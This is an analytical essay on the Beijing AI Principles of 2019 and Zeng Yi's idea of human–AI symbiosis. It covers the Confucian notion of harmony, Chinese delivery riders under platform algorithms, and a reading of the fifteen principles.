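# Human–AI Harmonious Symbiosis and the Beijing AI Principles

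## The documents, their authors and their order in time

The Beijing AI Principles are fifteen short statements about how people should research, develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released them on 25 May 2019. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. He had already published principles for harmony between humans and machines in 2018. One of the Beijing principles calls on all parties to cope with AI's effects together in a spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Symbiosis, a biological term for different organisms living closely together, is a theme in much of Zeng's later writing on AI. In 2023 he and two colleagues wrote rules of conduct for a future society of humans and living AI, and in 2025 he and fifteen co-authors based a research programme for the safety of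 very advanced AI on the same idea.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich democracies, published its own AI principles three days before the Beijing text. On 17 June 2019, an expert committee under China's science ministry issued eight national principles, which readers sometimes mistake for the fifteen Beijing principles.

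### Principle sets and soft law

An AI principle set is a published list of general aims and duties, such as safety, fairness or respect for privacy, that an organisation adopts or recommends to others. Most are short, and most do not say how to check whether a system meets them. An early Western example is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. On its page *AI Principles*, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people among the signatories. Institutions, rather than individuals, supported the Beijing text, which makes it harder to say exactly who agreed to what.

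Texts of this kind are soft law, published norms that guide conduct without legal force or penalties. A laboratory that disregards them risks its reputation and perhaps the goodwill of officials. By contrast, the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would require companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), China's industry ministry and nine other agencies issued the measures on a trial basis on 3 April 2026.

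Sets of AI principles multiplied between 2016 and 2019. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, compiled a timeline when the Beijing text came out. Five American companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. DeepMind published principles in October 2017, OpenAI its charter in April 2018, Google its principles in June 2018 and IBM a guide for designers in September 2018. Chinese firms took part as well. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, spoke about its AI principles at a government conference in May 2018, and a Tencent executive set out his company's thinking that December.

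There were several reasons for the rush. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, points to companies' wish to avoid a backlash from regulators or the public. The Chinese government's 2017 AI development plan also called for an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. TechNode read the publication of the Beijing text in English as a bid to join an international conversation that Western voices dominated. It surely also helped that principles are easy to issue. MERICS found that few Chinese companies had turned their high-level commitments into concrete procedures. By the middle of 2019, some people in the field were tired of AI principles. "We've got enough", a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said, in a remark that TechNode quoted.

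Zeng had spent months reading earlier sets of AI principles before he led the Beijing drafting. In January 2019 he, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu presented Linking AI Principles, a platform for comparing principle sets from around the world, at a workshop on AI safety. Some of the overlap between the Beijing text and its predecessors is therefore probably deliberate.

### Six texts in order

| Date | Document | Who wrote or issued it | Kind of text |
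|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Harmonious AI Principles | Zeng Yi, as sole author | A scholar's own principle set |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | The OECD Council | Recommendation of an intergovernmental body, revised since |
| 25 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Zeng Yi as lead drafter; BAAI released them | Principle set with institutional endorsers |
| 17 June 2019 | National Governance Principles | Expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology | Principle set of a government committee |
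| 29 January 2023 (date of posting) | 2023 Symbiosis Principles | Zeng Yi, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun, at the Center for Long-term AI | Principle set for a future society |
| April 2025 | Super Co-alignment paper | Zeng Yi and fifteen co-authors | Research paper |

The OECD and Beijing texts appeared three days apart, too close together for either to be a reply to the other, though the drafters may have known of each other's work in advance.

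Zeng contributed to five of the six documents, though not equally. He directs the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, whose list of such texts, *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, credits him as the author of the 2018 principles, as lead author of the Beijing text "with participation from Enmeng Lu", and as one of the main authors of the national principles. The centre is describing its own director's work, but outsiders agree on the main points. MERICS credits Zeng with leading the formulation of the Harmonious AI Principles, and he appears among the seven members of the national committee. The text that committee signed is weaker evidence of Zeng's own views than what he wrote alone.

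### Zeng Yi

Zeng works on brain-inspired AI, which aims to build intelligent machines based on models of how brains work. He leads a laboratory in this field at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and he is chief scientist of BrainCog, an open-source platform for such models. His scientific outlook matters for his ethics. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025) summarises an interview he gave before a lecture in November 2025. In the interview, he argued that present AI processes information without understanding it, and that AI might remain a tool, become a partner in human society or turn into an adversary, depending largely on how people build it now.

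Yi Zeng's posts have changed since the Beijing AI Principles appeared. Around 2019, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, he was deputy director of the Institute of Automation's centre for brain-inspired intelligence and directed BAAI's research centre on AI ethics and governance. The state news agency Xinhua called him "BAAI director" in its report on the release, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), which wrongly suggests that he led the whole academy rather than one of its centres.

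Newer biographies of Zeng focus on AI safety. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) introduces him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI that is much smarter than humans in line with human intentions and values. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* reports that the Institute of Automation runs the laboratory with Peking University and Beijing Normal University, and that the laboratory belongs to an AI safety governance network announced by the city of Beijing. Zeng was still dean of the safety institute in July 2026, when Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance* quoted him at a seminar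 in Beijing. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* still lists him as a professor at the Institute of Automation. The five affiliations he gives in Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, no longer include BAAI.

He also holds an unusual number of advisory seats. His own list, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, includes the science ministry's AI governance committee and the World Health Organization's expert group on AI ethics in health, both since 2019. It also includes UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics and the AI committee of China's national body for science and technology ethics, both since 2020, and the United Nations advisory body on AI, which the Secretary-General announced in October 2023. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng* adds a non-resident fellowship at the UN's institute for disarmament research. These seats let him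 advise people who write rules in China and at the UN, but they do not make his own papers Chinese or UN policy. The 2023 and 2025 texts in particular go well beyond the national principles.

### BAAI and the Center for Long-term AI

BAAI, a non-profit research institute, was founded in November 2018 and released the Beijing AI Principles about six months later. It later became better known for large AI models than for ethics. According to MERICS, BAAI's backers are the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing municipal government, and its founding members include technology giants and AI start-ups. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist over alleged military work.

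BAAI's backers tie it to the state, though it is not an arm of the state. TechNode guessed, reasonably, that the ministry had "very likely" approved the principles before publication. In the same article, it stressed that the State Council, China's cabinet, had not written or endorsed the text, and described the text as the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector.

Zeng is also the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, where Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun are senior research fellows. The three drafted the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which lists their names but no endorsing universities, ministries or companies. The *Principles* calls itself a current version and invites institutions and scholars elsewhere to help improve it. It is best read as a proposal from three researchers,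 not as China's position on superintelligence.

### The release in May 2019 and who endorsed it

Sources disagree about when the Beijing AI Principles were released. The drafters give 25 May 2019 in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Three other sources give 28 May: TechNode; New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the national principles with an introduction; and Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (2019), *Beijing AI Principles*, a reprint in the German data-protection journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*.

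The earlier date, 25 May, is right. On the evening of Sunday 26 May, two days before the later date, Xinhua reported that the principles had come out on Saturday. The later date may have come from press coverage. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) is dated 28 May but gives 25 May as the day of the release, so a reader could confuse the two. The sources for 28 May are also not all independent. The sentence with the date in the German reprint matches TechNode's opening sentence almost word for word, so one was probably copied from the other or both were based on the same notice.

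The full list of endorsers is unclear. According to the drafters' page, leading universities, national research institutions and an industry alliance officially endorsed the text on the day of release. The drafters name Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Automation and Computing Technology) and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA). They name no company, but "e.g." and "etc." mark the list as incomplete. A caption on the page mentions a signed endorsement but does not give the signatures.

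Xinhua listed the same universities and institutes, together with an "industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". Other reports left out the league. TechNode reported that "companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, and Tencent" had endorsed the principles, and Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* also listed the three firms among the endorsers. The wording of the earliest report explains how the later claim could have arisen, so it is safer to say that an alliance that included these companies endorsed the principles.

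An alliance's signature does not commit each of its members. The same problem arose within days with another body of similar name, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline on 31 May 2019. The AIIA had 29 vice-chairs, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and more than 250 regular members. In the introduction to New America's *Translation* of the pledge, the translators noted that it was unclear whether all of these members would sign.

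According to MERICS, companies did help shape the Beijing text, which came out of a deliberation between universities and companies under BAAI's leadership. Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent may also have signed in their own names, since the published list is open-ended. But the drafters do not say they did, and the news reports are not enough evidence to hold any of these firms to the fifteen principles.

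### Telling the fifteen principles from the eight

The Beijing AI Principles and the National Governance Principles are easy to confuse. They appeared 23 days apart, Zeng worked on both, and the science ministry backed both BAAI and the national committee. They also share much of their vocabulary, including harmony between humans and machines. The name adds to the confusion because journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean the Chinese government. In 2019, a commenter in the forum thread *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* explained that here it meant a group of institutes and companies that mostly happened to be in the city.

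| | Beijing AI Principles | National Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Fifteen | Eight |
| Arrangement | Three groups: research and development (seven), use (three), governance (five) | One numbered list |
| First principle | "Do Good" | "Harmony and friendliness" |
| Issuer | BAAI | National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee |
| Date | 25 May 2019 | 17 June 2019 |
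| Names superintelligence | Yes, in the last principle | No; the last principle refers to more advanced AI in general |

The quickest way to identify the eight principles is by the signature at the end of the Chinese original, which gives the name of the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) and the date. The ministry had set up this committee in March 2019, with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as chair. According to New America, its other members included Zeng, three more academics and executives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. The minister said in May, the month BAAI released its own principles, that the committee was drafting the national text. A timeline in MERICS's *Various Chinese actors have tackled AI ethics issues* (2023) lists one text under BAAI and the other under the ministry.

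They also differ in rank. In 2021 MERICS called the national principles the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. On 31 October 2019 Li Meng, then vice-minister of science and technology, opened a conference organised by BAAI. According to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), a Chinese news report on the event, he cited the national committee's principles as the expression of China's basic attitude to responsible AI. The report's account of his speech does not mention the fifteen principles that BAAI had released five months earlier.

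## What harmony and symbiosis mean in these texts

Several of these texts call for harmony. The Confucian ideal behind the word is *he* (和), in which different things fit together without becoming the same. English readers may take "harmony" to mean an absence of disagreement, but the classic illustration of *he* criticizes a courtier for agreeing too much.

### Harmony and sameness

The story comes from the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, and Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water* (2013) gives it in both languages. The Duke of Qi remarks that Ju alone is in harmony with him. His minister Yanzi replies that Ju is merely the same as the duke. He explains that harmony is like a stew. The cook combines water, vinegar, salt, plums and meat over a fire, adds what is lacking and tones down what is too strong. Ruler and minister should work together like this, with the minister pointing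 out what is wrong with the things the duke approves and what is right in the things he rejects. Ju only repeats the duke's opinions, which is like seasoning water with water.

Confucius used the same contrast, between harmony and sameness (*tong*), to judge character. In Analects 13.23, as translated in Li's *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008), the morally refined person "harmonizes but does not seek sameness", and the petty person does the reverse. Li concludes from the classics that harmony is not "perfect agreement". The parties stay different, and the tension between them sustains the harmony. Each accepts limits on what it does and gets room to flourish in return. Monopoly and hegemony are contrary to the idea. Getting along is not enough either, since the Confucian thinker Xunzi called it fawning to harmonize with others by wickedness.

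In Yanzi's comparison, a cook decides how much salt the stew needs, but the ruler and his minister reach a better judgement because the minister objects. A harmonious society could therefore be one that an expert balances from above, or one in which the parties correct one another. The difference matters a great deal when those parties are companies, workers and machines.

### Zeng's version of harmony

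In his 2020 slides for the German Ethics Council, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng treats harmony and optimizing symbiosis as one idea and traces it to Confucian harmony. He lists harmony among self, family and governments, then among different races and countries, and finally between humans and AI.

Most of this list is traditional. Li describes levels of harmony that run from the person through the family and the state to the human world, and then to a universe of humanity, Heaven and Earth, with no mention of machines. Zeng added machines, and he needs a separate argument for doing so, because by his own account present AI does not understand what it processes. Such a machine cannot object as Yanzi did, and it is hard to see what flourishing would mean for it. For present systems, harmony between humans and AI makes most sense as harmony among the people whom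 an AI system connects, ranks or directs.

Zeng also names two ideas related to the Confucian ideal. He describes the Japanese concept of *wa* as "peaceful unity and conformity" in a group whose members put a harmonious community ahead of their personal interests. He sums up ubuntu, an African philosophy, as "I am because we are". A person with ubuntu does not feel threatened by the abilities of others, and is diminished when others are humiliated or tortured.

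These related ideas are in tension. Conformity is close to what Yanzi disliked in Ju, while ubuntu gives everyone a reason to care when the group mistreats one of its members. Zeng's slogan, "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", plainly fits the Confucian idea, but his slides give no rule for when the peace of a group conflicts with the interests of a member. He may have given one in the talk.

### Symbiosis, and what "optimizing" adds

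In biology, symbiosis is a much less friendly word than it sounds. When Anton de Bary introduced the term in 1878, his definition, which *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses* quotes, left open who gains. Biologists then divided such relationships by their effect on each partner's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* gives the usual scheme:

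- In mutualism, both partners gain.
- In commensalism, one gains and the relationship leaves the other unaffected.
- In parasitism, one gains and the other loses.

Some biologists wanted to reserve "symbiosis" for mutualism, but textbooks now use the broad sense, in which a tapeworm lives in symbiosis with its host. *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes*, a paper on standard vocabulary for describing genes, calls the use of "symbiosis" for mutualism "common but incorrect". It also treats mutualism, commensalism and parasitism as parts of a continuum along which a relationship can move as the partners develop or their surroundings change.

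Symbiosis with AI therefore need not benefit humans, and a relationship that starts out well may not stay that way. Biological fitness is also hard to apply to an AI system, which has no offspring in the ordinary sense. If fitness is measured by the number of users instead, a system could thrive by being hard to give up. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) uses "symbiotic" in another sense, for a human and an AI that think together as one coupled unit. It still warns that people who hand over their judgement without clear limits may lose the skill of judging. The pair could perform better together even as the human became less capable.

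"Optimizing" seems meant to close this gap by specifying the best symbiosis, but the slogan includes no measure of what is best. For example, a harsh work schedule might gain a company 10 units and lose its workers 2, while a gentle one gains the company 4 and the workers 3. The harsh schedule has the higher total, 8 against 7, but requiring both sides to gain, as in mutualism, rules it out.

Another possible measure comes from Li, who writes that harmony constrains each party and also gives each "optimal space to flourish". This fits Zeng's Confucian derivation better than a sum does, and it explains why more of a good thing is not always better, as with salt in a stew. But this measure is not a number, and the company and the workers will disagree about who has enough space, so somebody has to decide.

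In a diagram on global governance, Zeng puts "Optimizing Symbiosis" together with extending common views, reducing differences and controlling differences, but he does not say who would do the optimizing. Li holds that harmony does not require the world to eliminate or even reduce differences. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology*, a draft from two centres that Zeng directs, uses similar words in a passage on peace between cultures, where "differences" most likely means disputes. Even so, whoever decides which differences need reducing has considerable power over the result. Zeng's slides also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is one they really desire, and the same caution applies to optimizing symbiosis.

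### What harmony is not

Harmony in Yanzi's sense requires an adviser who objects, so it is not the same as obedience. An AI system that tells its user whatever the user wants to hear resembles Ju, who agreed with whatever his duke said. Harmony does not imply equality either. The *Li Ji*, one of the Confucian classics, asks husbands to be appropriate and wives to be deferential, and Li thinks modern Confucians must turn this into an equal partnership. The ideal by itself is compatible with a subordinate role for AI, provided the AI voices its objections.

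Harmony also does not require consensus. Wong (2025) writes in *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State* that the early Confucian ideal recognises a need to accommodate disagreement and contest. People can live in harmony under a rule that some of them would have written differently, if those who disagreed were heard and can reopen the question later. A unanimous vote does not prove harmony, because some people may have been afraid to vote no.

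Aggregate welfare, everyone's benefits minus everyone's losses, does not measure how the parties relate to one another. A generous master and a contented servant might produce a high total, but harmony also depends on whether the servant can correct the master.

Human-centred AI, which is designed and judged by how it serves human beings, is the hardest of these ideas to separate from harmony. Zeng lists it and Harmonious AI as different schools of thought, and he contrasts a "Human Centric" vision with an "Ecology/Cosmos Centric" one. That matches Li's view that the world exists for the "myriad things" and not for one kind alone. Yet the draft guidelines on digital technology place "Harmony and symbiosis" next to a value called "For human" and require meaningful human control at all times. In those guidelines, the partners in symbiosis are life, the environment and ecosystems, and technology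 is a means of protecting them. For AI as it now exists, harmony therefore differs from human-centred AI mainly in its concern for nature. The two would differ on machines only if AI became a living member of society, as Zeng later proposed it might.

### The delivery riders

These distinctions apply to food-delivery riders in China, whom Zeng discusses in his slides, citing a report by TechNode (2020) on public criticism of the platforms Meituan and Ele.me. The criticism followed an investigation by the magazine *Renwu*, which Chuang (2020) translated. In 2016, according to a former station manager, Meituan allowed riders up to an hour for a three-kilometre delivery. The limit fell to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Many riders sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic because being late could bring bad reviews, lower pay and even dismissal. One rider in Shanghai estimated he would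 deliver half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* reports 196 accidents involving riders in Chengdu in the first seven months of 2018, with 155 injuries or deaths.

On his slide, Zeng describes growing pressure on drivers to deliver faster. If others can do it, so can you, and if you do not, you pay a fine. He adds, "If you really do it, you could die." He blames the AI for not understanding what speeding up means to a driver. This is true but incomplete. *Renwu* also found a supervisor at Ele.me who admitted that staff intervened in the system to make conditions harder for riders. Even if the software had understood traffic better, it would still have served managers who wanted faster deliveries. Zeng's slide does not answer the useful question of what the platform should be required to do.

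A rights test identifies what each rider can claim, however much others would gain from refusing it. Most obviously, riders should not lose pay for obeying traffic laws. The platform would have to set delivery time limits that riders can meet at legal speeds and drop penalties for delays outside their control. It would also owe them a minimum wage, injury cover and a fair hearing of appeals. Some of these protections now exist. An app in Suzhou, described in Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), adds the time a rider waits at red lights back to the delivery window. A public scheme for occupational injuries had 34.59 million people enrolled by the end of July 2026, and the riders among them pay nothing for it. Once the platform has met such claims, a rights test gives little guidance on how it should share the remaining gains.

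Under a welfare test, the platform would add up the effects on everyone, including customers and pedestrians. By November 2026, both Meituan and Taobao Flash Shopping (formerly Ele.me) had abolished fines for lateness. According to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), late orders rose by only about 0.8% in some trial cities without the fines, and complaints fell by 12%. On those figures, the fines did almost nothing for customers, so the test clearly favours dropping them. But the article gives no source for the figures and leaves out accidents, which the test would have to count. One customer also feared slower service in heavy rain and at rush hour. If the trials had gone badly for customers, the same test might have supported bringing the fines back. Fast delivery saves very many people a few minutes each, so the result depends on how the platform weighs that time against serious injuries.

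A harmony test starts with the relationship and checks whether one party has become too strong, whether the burden of adjusting falls on a party that cannot refuse it, and whether that party can get a bad rule changed. The platforms' early responses did poorly on this test. Sheehan and Du (2022) recount in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that Meituan gave riders eight extra minutes the day after the *Renwu* article. Ele.me added a button for customers who were willing to wait five minutes longer, and critics objected that it had passed the problem to the customers. In its defence, Meituan told Seow and Zhang (2021) that riders could contest unfair fines, and that it calculated each journey in four ways and used the longest time. But one rider said, "It's useless to complain," and a channel for objections gives riders no influence if they do not trust it.

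There is also a Confucian reason to distrust the fines themselves. Confucius said that people governed by decrees and punishments learn to avoid the punishment and feel no shame, and riders did avoid the fine for lateness by running red lights.

In 2021 the government took the cook's approach. Seven official bodies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" and instead use a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中, literally "the algorithm takes the middle"), which balances several factors and allows riders more time. The phrase resembles Confucian language about equilibrium, but officials set the balance and riders had no part in maintaining it.

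The changes of 2026 come closer to Yanzi's picture of people who correct one another. In March the official union federation, the labour ministry and two business federations issued trial guidelines for negotiating platform rules and algorithms. 赵 (2026) reports in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* that the union federation held 68 meetings to collect workers' views. By 10 November, 18 large platforms had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers. The logistics company SF promised 30 days' notice of major changes that affect pay, and the ride-hailing company T3 promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours. According to The Next Web, central rules from the same year require platforms to negotiate over their algorithms when a union asks and to hand over the necessary information.

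Industry-wide negotiation also addresses a problem that no single platform could solve. A platform that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster one. In May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator complained that some companies would not act until their competitors had changed, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms*.

City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders* reports that late riders at Taobao Flash Shopping now lose points instead of money, and those with low scores get worse orders. At Meituan, riders who are late too often must take training or stop accepting orders for a while. Lateness can therefore still reduce a rider's income indirectly. Under a harmony test, the agreements would count as a start, and the remaining question would be whether riders can now get the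 points system changed too.

The three tests often agree, which is why the end of the fines was easy to praise. In other cases they come apart:

| Case | Rights test | Welfare test | Harmony test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders can be on time only by breaking traffic laws | Forbids it, whatever customers gain | Depends on the weight of injuries against saved time | Forbids it, because one party carries the whole burden |
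| A platform sets generous limits without consulting riders | Allows it, unless riders have a right to take part | Allows it if total gains exceed total costs | Objects, because riders cannot correct the platform |
| Riders' representatives accept unpaid waiting time in return for steadier work | Forbids it if each rider has a right to that pay | Depends on the sums | May allow it as a fair adjustment |
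| Riders strike and stop deliveries for a day | Protects the strike | Weighs lost meals and income against later gains | Depends on whether harmony means correction or calm |

### Harmony and dissent

Riders have tried to organise strikes like the one in the last row on their own, and Sheehan and Du report that the police detained them. In the summer of 2021 the government also ordered the platforms to relax their algorithms, which left riders with better schedules but no safe way to demand them. Sheehan and Du see this as a long-standing method in which the state arrests protest organisers and also fixes the cause of the public's anger.

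The main objection to harmony as a political ideal is that it can be used to justify suppressing dissent. In the 2000s the Chinese leadership made "harmonious society" one of its slogans, and internet users mocked censorship by saying that a deleted post had "been harmonized". Critics can find support for this objection in the AI texts too. The draft guidelines on digital technology warn against using it to cause "disruptions and upheavals in the existing social order". An official could easily apply those words to riders who organise a strike in a group chat.

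Li acknowledges that Chinese rulers, ancient and contemporary, have often suppressed individuals in the name of social harmony. He argues that they betrayed the ideal, since the classics warn against repressing differences for the sake of agreement. Yanzi's speech supports him, because a ruler who jails his critics and keeps his flatterers has chosen the kind of agreement Ju offered. Li also reports a deeper liberal complaint, that an ideal which places the good of individuals inside the good of the whole will eventually sacrifice them, and he leaves that dispute unsettled.

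*Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020), an earlier article by Wong, argues more carefully that harmony and the freedom to think differently can be compatible and even support each other, though conflict between them is always possible. It compares the Confucian ideal with the religious pluralism of the Indian king Asoka.

The reply is convincing about what harmony means, since anyone who silences critics in the name of *he* has confused it with *tong*. But the ideal is much weaker as a safeguard. Yanzi is a minister speaking to his ruler, and the passage does not extend his role to ordinary people. He even praises good government because under it the people "lack the desire to struggle". The duke can also ignore or punish him, so this kind of remonstrance depends on the ruler's patience.

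Riders and other people subject to an algorithm need more than that. If harmony is to include their objections, they must be able to object without risking arrest or their income, even when objecting disturbs the calm. This protection is a right, and it has to come from outside the classical sources. The official unions' 2026 agreements give riders a voice through an approved channel, but they do not show that a rider who organises outside that channel would now be safe.

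## What the Beijing AI Principles ask of developers

Seven of the fifteen Beijing AI Principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. A short preamble presents them as an "initiative" in support of "a community of common destiny" and of AI that benefits people and nature. The German reprint translates "community of common destiny", a slogan of Chinese foreign policy, as a "human community with a shared future".

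In the English text published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, only two of the fifteen principles name the people who should act. "Be Responsible" addresses researchers and developers, and "Use Wisely and Properly" addresses users. The others use phrases such as "measures should be taken", which don't specify who should take them. This matters little in the research and development group, where the principles clearly apply to whoever builds the system. In the other two groups, a developer can easily assume that a customer or the government will do what the principle requires.

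The official English text usually uses "should" and never "must". Xinhua's English report on the release, which China Daily carried, has "shall" in many of the same places, which sounds more like law. The report's wording differs so much from the official English that the reporter probably translated from the Chinese, so it is a useful second version where the official English is unclear.

### Research and development

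"Do Good" is the broadest of the seven principles for developers. Under it, they should design AI to promote the progress of society, sustainable development and the well-being of "society and ecology". A laboratory could hardly use this to decide whether to start or stop a project, because developers can claim that almost any product promotes progress. But the principle includes the environment, so a developer cannot defend a wasteful system only by pointing to satisfied customers.

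Under the principle "For Humanity", research and development should serve humanity, conform to human values and the "overall interests of mankind", and "sufficiently" respect human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. These aims can conflict, for example when a hospital's records might help a laboratory train a model that detects cancer early, which is in the general interest, but some patients refuse to share theirs. The principle requires respect for both the general interest and the patients' privacy, but does not specify how much privacy is sufficient.

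The same principle contains the text's only prohibition, in garbled English: AI "should not be used to against, utilize or harm human beings". The China Daily version has "counter, use, or harm people". "Utilize" probably means "exploit" here, since the ordinary Chinese word for it, *liyong* (利用), can mean either. Taken literally, a ban on using people would rule out every delivery platform, because these platforms use their riders' labour.

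Even on this reading, the ban is very wide. Facial recognition that helps the police find a suspect works against that suspect, and an AI weapon harms people on purpose. The principles make no exception for police or armies. The drafters may not have meant to outlaw military AI, but a strict reader could fairly say they did. This is awkward for BAAI, given the American allegations of military work. It is also unclear whom the ban covers. It is listed among the principles for developers but concerns how AI is "used", so a company that sells a system to a fraudster could argue that only the fraudster broke it.

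Under "For Humanity", people have values, interests and rights, and AI should serve them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) says that Zeng's 2018 principles also included the ideas that AI should have privacy and that humans should not show bias towards machines. In the Beijing text, privacy belongs to humans, and bias is a fault that developers should reduce in their systems. The text says several times that AI should benefit nature, but it never describes AI as having interests of its own. Zeng may have left out machine privacy because universities and an industry alliance were unlikely to endorse it, or because he was writing for the systems of 2019.

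"Be Responsible" is the clearest duty on developers. They should consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and "take concrete actions to reduce and avoid them". In the China Daily version, they should "try their best" to control and avoid the risks, which is easier to satisfy. For example, a company that holds three meetings about how criminals might use its voice-cloning tool and then launches the tool unchanged could claim to have tried, but not to have taken concrete action.

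"Control Risks" covers the safety of the data, the AI system itself and the surroundings where it operates. Under this principle, developers should continuously work to make their systems more mature, robust, reliable and controllable. A robust system keeps working in conditions its designers did not expect. The principle sets no minimum level for these qualities, so a developer that cuts its system's failure rate from 10% to 5% has made the effort, even if 5% is far too high for a system that drives a car.

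"Be Ethical" calls for design methods that make a system trustworthy. Its examples include making the system as fair as possible, reducing discrimination, and making it more transparent, explainable, predictable, traceable, auditable and accountable. The words "may include" introduce these examples, so a developer could skip some of them and still claim to comply. Auditability matters most, because without it nobody outside the company can check the rest. The principle lists accountability as a feature of the system, whereas the separate National Governance Principles, in New America's translation, go further and call for a mechanism that sets out the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries.

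The last two principles in the group concern who gains from AI. Under "Be Diverse and Inclusive," developers should try to benefit as many people as possible, especially those whom AI applications would otherwise neglect. A speech-recognition system that works only for speakers of standard Mandarin would fall short of this principle. "Open and Share" encourages open AI platforms, to prevent monopolies over data and platforms and to give different regions and industries equal opportunities to develop.

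### Use

"Use Wisely and Properly" asks users to know how to run a system as its designers intended, and to understand its effects well enough to avoid misuse. Users can hardly do this unless the developer has told them what the system cannot do, so the principle in effect also requires a good manual, though the text never mentions one.

The Beijing AI Principles call for ensuring that "stakeholders", not only users, give "sufficient informed-consent about the impact of the system" on their rights and interests. Stakeholders would include a job applicant whom a company screens with AI. If the principle requires real consent, each applicant can refuse the screening, though refusing helps little if it means losing the job. If it requires only that applicants know about the screening, it is much easier to comply with but protects them much less.

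The principle also calls for "data and service revocation mechanisms" for unexpected circumstances. This presumably means that users can withdraw their data and that a provider can shut down a service that goes wrong. The principle ties these mechanisms only to the rights of users, so they don't cover a rejected applicant who never used the system.

Under "Education and Training", stakeholders should be able to get help adapting to AI psychologically and emotionally as well as technically. The principle doesn't specify who should provide this help, so employers, developers and schools could each reasonably wait for the others to provide it.

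### Governance

Two of the five governance principles are about the rules themselves. Under "Adaptation and Moderation", principles, policies and laws should be revised as AI develops, and measures should match the state of the technology, so a rule can come too early as well as too late. "Subdivision and Implementation" calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields to supplement the fifteen short principles, and for implementation through the whole life cycle of research, development and application.

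*Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a more detailed set of principles on the same research centre's website, holds products for children to "higher standards" of reliability, controllability and safety, and asks for much stricter privacy protection. It says children and their guardians should be able to refuse data collection, have data erased, and know when a child is dealing with a machine. There should also be a timely way to correct errors, and severe punishment for people who abuse AI to violate children's rights. Xiaomi, Megvii and other companies endorsed the principles. Parents can check at least some of this themselves, for example by asking an app's maker to delete their child's data.

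### "Optimizing Employment"

This principle asks for an "inclusive attitude" towards AI's possible impact on jobs and a "cautious attitude" towards promoting applications that may have "huge impacts" on jobs. It also encourages exploring ways for humans and AI to work together and new kinds of work that suit human strengths.

"Inclusive" is odd English here. The usual Chinese equivalent, *baorong* (包容), also means tolerant, and on that reading the Beijing AI Principles ask people to accept that AI will change employment. The two attitudes are then compatible, since under them society should not oppose automation in general but should go slowly with applications that could eliminate very many jobs.

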